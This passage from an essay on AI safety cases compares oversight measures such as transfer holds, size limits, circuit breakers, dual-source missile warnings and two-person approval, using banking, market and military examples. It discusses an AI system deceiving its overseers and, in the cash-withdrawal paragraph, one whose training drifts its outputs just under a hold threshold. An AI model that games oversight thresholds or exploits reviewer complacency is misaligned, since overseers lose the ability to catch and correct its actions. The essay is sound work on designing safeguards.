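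In the earlier example, an exploit had a 5 per cent chance of working and causing an irreversible harm of 1,000 units, for an expected loss of 50 units. A one-day delay cuts that loss to about 3.5 units, and a three-day delay cuts it to about 0.02. The first day of waiting saves more than 46 units, while the next two save only about 3.5. Whether the extra two days are worthwhile depends on how much is lost by delaying all the sound acts.

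These figures depend on the exponential assumption, which is generous. It implies that every falsehood is equally easy to notice, but some are much better hidden. Suppose 19 falsehoods in 20 take nine hours to detect on average, and the twentieth takes 312 days, the average duration Bilge and Dumitras found for attacks on undisclosed software flaws.

| Delay | Missed if all take 9 hours on average | Missed if 1 in 20 takes 312 days on average |
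|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7% | 11.6% |
| 72 hours | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 30 days | practically none | 4.5% |
| 1 year | practically none | 1.6% |

Nearly all the easy falsehoods are caught within three days, but hardly any of the others are caught in the next 27. A safety case that used the 0.03 per cent figure would be wrong by a factor of about 150, and its author might be unable to tell, because the well-hidden falsehoods are missing from past records.

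More basically, a delay helps only if someone can discover the falsehood before the harm occurs. In the microbe example, the shellfish in the test tank died ten days after the reviewers approved the design. If the ship had waited a fortnight, the dead shellfish would have stopped it. But if the technicians had emptied the tank on day thirty, the ship could have waited for years without anyone discovering the problem. The nine-hour average has the same weakness, because it comes from attacks that were already claiming victims. An act on hold has harmed nobody yet, so somebody has to keep looking for trouble during the delay.

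### How holds on bank transfers have worked

Singapore's main retail banks introduced a delay of this kind on 15 October 2025. The rule covers accounts holding at least S$50,000 (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025). If a digital transfer would bring the total leaving an account within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank rejects it or holds it for 24 hours. The association calls the hold a "cognitive break", during which customers may realise that somebody is deceiving them and cancel.

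Scam losses in Singapore have fallen since the hold began, but the police do not estimate how much of the fall is due to the hold. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims lost about S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, 17.9 per cent less than a year earlier, and cases involving S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5 per cent. Losses were already falling before the hold began, and the police and other agencies introduced many other measures in the same period, such as blocking phone lines and caning convicted scammers.

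The pattern across types of fraud is at least consistent with delay working best against deceptions that victims soon discover. Losses to phishing, which victims typically discover when they notice payments they did not make, fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million. Losses to investment scams, the most costly type, fell by only 5.1 per cent. In many of these scams, a fake website or app shows the victim's money growing, and the victim discovers the fraud only when trying to withdraw it. During a 24-hour hold, such a victim would still see nothing wrong.

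Fraudsters can also get around the rule because it doesn't cover cash withdrawals. The police describe a continuing trend of scammers who pose as officials and get victims to hand over cash, gold or luxury watches in person. Avoiding a hold this way takes someone who knows the rule and can talk the victim into another method. A system that knows nothing about its overseers could not plan that, so the absence of a human model would be an advantage here. Further training could still select for the same behaviour, though. If overseers hold any release above 50 kilograms and reward the system for releases that go ahead, its designs may drift towards releases of 49 kilograms.

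Britain gives banks and other payment firms more time but leaves more to their judgement. Since October 2024 they have been able to delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the payer, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A delay alone does not help payers who remain deceived throughout it. Companies and trade bodies that commented on the draft guidance pointed out that a payer who has come to trust the fraudster may send the money through another firm.

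British losses to this kind of fraud then fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026). The evaluation mainly credits a different rule, which made payment firms reimburse victims, and does not assess the power to delay payments. It found that the firms with the most fraud beforehand, which had the strongest reason to improve, improved the most. It also found signs that some fraud had moved to payments the rule did not cover, with losses on transfers abroad rising by £39 million a year.

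Fraud checks burden honest customers. In a reply to Parliament published by Mondo Visione, the Singapore government conceded that a substantial number of the transfers that banks flag turn out to be legitimate. Fintech News Singapore describes complaints from people whose banks had held transfers to their own accounts at other banks. The banks refused to exempt these transfers because they cannot confirm who owns an account at another bank, and because scammers have moved money through victims' own accounts before. In New Zealand, a customer who wanted to send $500,000 to buy gold said that a fraud check had cost him money because the exchange rate moved while he waited. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that the ombudsman rejected his complaint about the delay, though he accepted $1,500 for the way the bank had explained it.

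Delaying a purchase of gold does little harm, but some decisions cannot wait. Engineers running a power grid in a cold spell, or a president facing an apparent missile attack, may have only minutes to decide. Overseers who cannot delay an act have to limit it or check it instead.

### Limits on the size of one act

Delay makes a loss less likely, but it doesn't reduce the loss if the deception outlasts the delay. A limit on what one person can do caps the loss, though that person is just as likely to be fooled. A rule requiring Arup's finance employee to call headquarters after one large transfer would have prevented the other 14.

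Stock exchanges limit how far prices can move before people have time to think. In the United States, each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share averaging $25, the band normally runs from $23.75 to $26.25, and no trade may take place outside it. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The LULD (limit up/limit down) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions when a price reached the edge. About one in nine led to a pause, and in the rest traders resolved the matter within 15 seconds.

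The exchanges also halt trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 if it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. These halts occurred four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the index crossed the 7 per cent line one second after the market opened. Representatives of the exchanges, working with advisers from large trading firms, concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges run the system themselves, so an independent assessment would carry more weight.

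The timeline in the same report shows that on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March it ended 12 per cent down. The halts did not fail, since the bad news was true and prices had reason to fall. But a 7 per cent threshold with a 15-minute pause limits the speed of a loss, not its total. The limits also miss small, fast errors. The false tweet of 2013 moved the Dow Jones index by about 1 per cent, and a similar fall today would be far too small to halt the market.

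Halts have drawbacks. Markets Media reports World Federation of Exchanges research that found traders become more reluctant to offer to buy and sell after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one share. Badly chosen limits also stop trading unnecessarily. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that a change in how exchanges set a share's first reference price of the day cut the number of pauses by more than 75 per cent.

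Some acts have no small version, and this is the hardest problem for size limits. A city can build one tunnel before it builds ten, and a bank can send one million before it sends fifteen million. But a microbe that reproduces in the sea will multiply, so a rule that allowed the release of only one gram would mostly just delay the damage. Software that copies itself, as NotPetya did, poses the same problem. For such things, the only size limit that works is a limit on where they can spread, such as a sealed tank or a network with no outside connection.

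### A check that relies on different evidence

American forces require two different sources of information to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch, a practice known as dual phenomenology, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The sources are mainly satellites and radars, which together showed that the apparent attack of 1979 was a false alarm.

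*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 military instruction, released after a freedom of information request, that gives an unusually frank account of how such a check works from day to day. The instruction may no longer be in force, though Hayes thinks its main design still holds.

First, the military does not expect perfection. According to the instruction, the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated", only adjusted against the need to detect real launches. Commanders demand more accuracy when a mistaken response could do more harm. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, they accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning, because the soldiers have very little time to take cover and lose little by taking cover needlessly. For an attack on North America, where the response might be a nuclear launch, they demand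 much stricter accuracy.

Coverage is also incomplete. The military rates each type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which an attack might come. A green rating can therefore leave up to a quarter of that area without a second source, and an officer who sees only the colour would not know this.

Finally, the warning systems for troops abroad and for the homeland share satellites and ground stations. Hayes warns that a flaw in this shared equipment could affect both. The check is still worth having because the two systems use separate radars, but comparing two displays fed by the same satellite would add little.

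Reviewers of the transit system could have a different team estimate maintenance costs from the records of old railways, without looking at the proposed design's figures. This protects against the hidden costs in year thirty-one only if the old records cover more than thirty years of operation. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a second source of evidence that its developers did not use for training or approval. In both cases, the second source has to differ from the first in the respect that matters, and people who have never been fooled in that respect may not know what it is.

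### When two people approve

Many organisations require a second person to approve anything serious. Citigroup had such a rule in April 2024, when an employee credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reports that the payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error before the bank processed it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's accounts an hour and a half after the payment went through, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

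The error was not subtle, since the number was larger than the yearly output of most of the world's economies combined. The two people who looked at the transaction missed it, and the third caught it by looking at a different source of evidence, its effect on the accounts. The bank was also lucky that the mistake was an internal credit, which it could reverse.

Reviewers who check the same actions may stop checking carefully. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and the first reviewer catches nine in ten of the bad ones. The second reviewer then sees one bad action in about 10,000, which at 20 approvals a day is one in roughly two years of work. Almost all of this reviewer's experience suggests that approving is fine. If the second reviewer reads carefully one time in five and otherwise approves without checking, the two together miss about 8 per cent of bad actions, instead of the 1 per cent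 that two careful reviewers would miss.

This is a problem for step 2 of the vigilance argument as well as for the rule. Overseers learn from being fooled, but they also learn to trust the system in the periods between deceptions. If it seldom misleads them, most of their experience teaches them to trust it.

A weaker version of the rule requires one person to act twice. Under the 2011 instruction, operators who send warnings to troops abroad must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against an accidental press but not a false belief, since someone who believes the report will press twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. A safety case that relies on such a rule has to consider whether people will still follow it under those conditions.

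### What AI developers have adopted so far

Developers have taken up the written argument more visibly than the limits. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how each company will handle dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have published templates for others to use. Most of this work concerns the decision to release a finished model, and much of it is about whether the model has a dangerous capability.

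A case of that kind can support the claim that a system has fewer ways to deceive people, but it cannot bound the loss, for the same reason that the vigilance argument cannot. The maximum harm depends on how much a bank will transfer in a day, how long a ship waits in harbour and who else has to agree, and a model's developer usually controls none of these. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable a system is, the more it needs safe organisations around it. A developer who sells one transit system to a thousand cities could make it a condition of sale that each city builds in stages and uses its own cost estimates. Otherwise, the developer's safety case would have to assume that the cities take these precautions.
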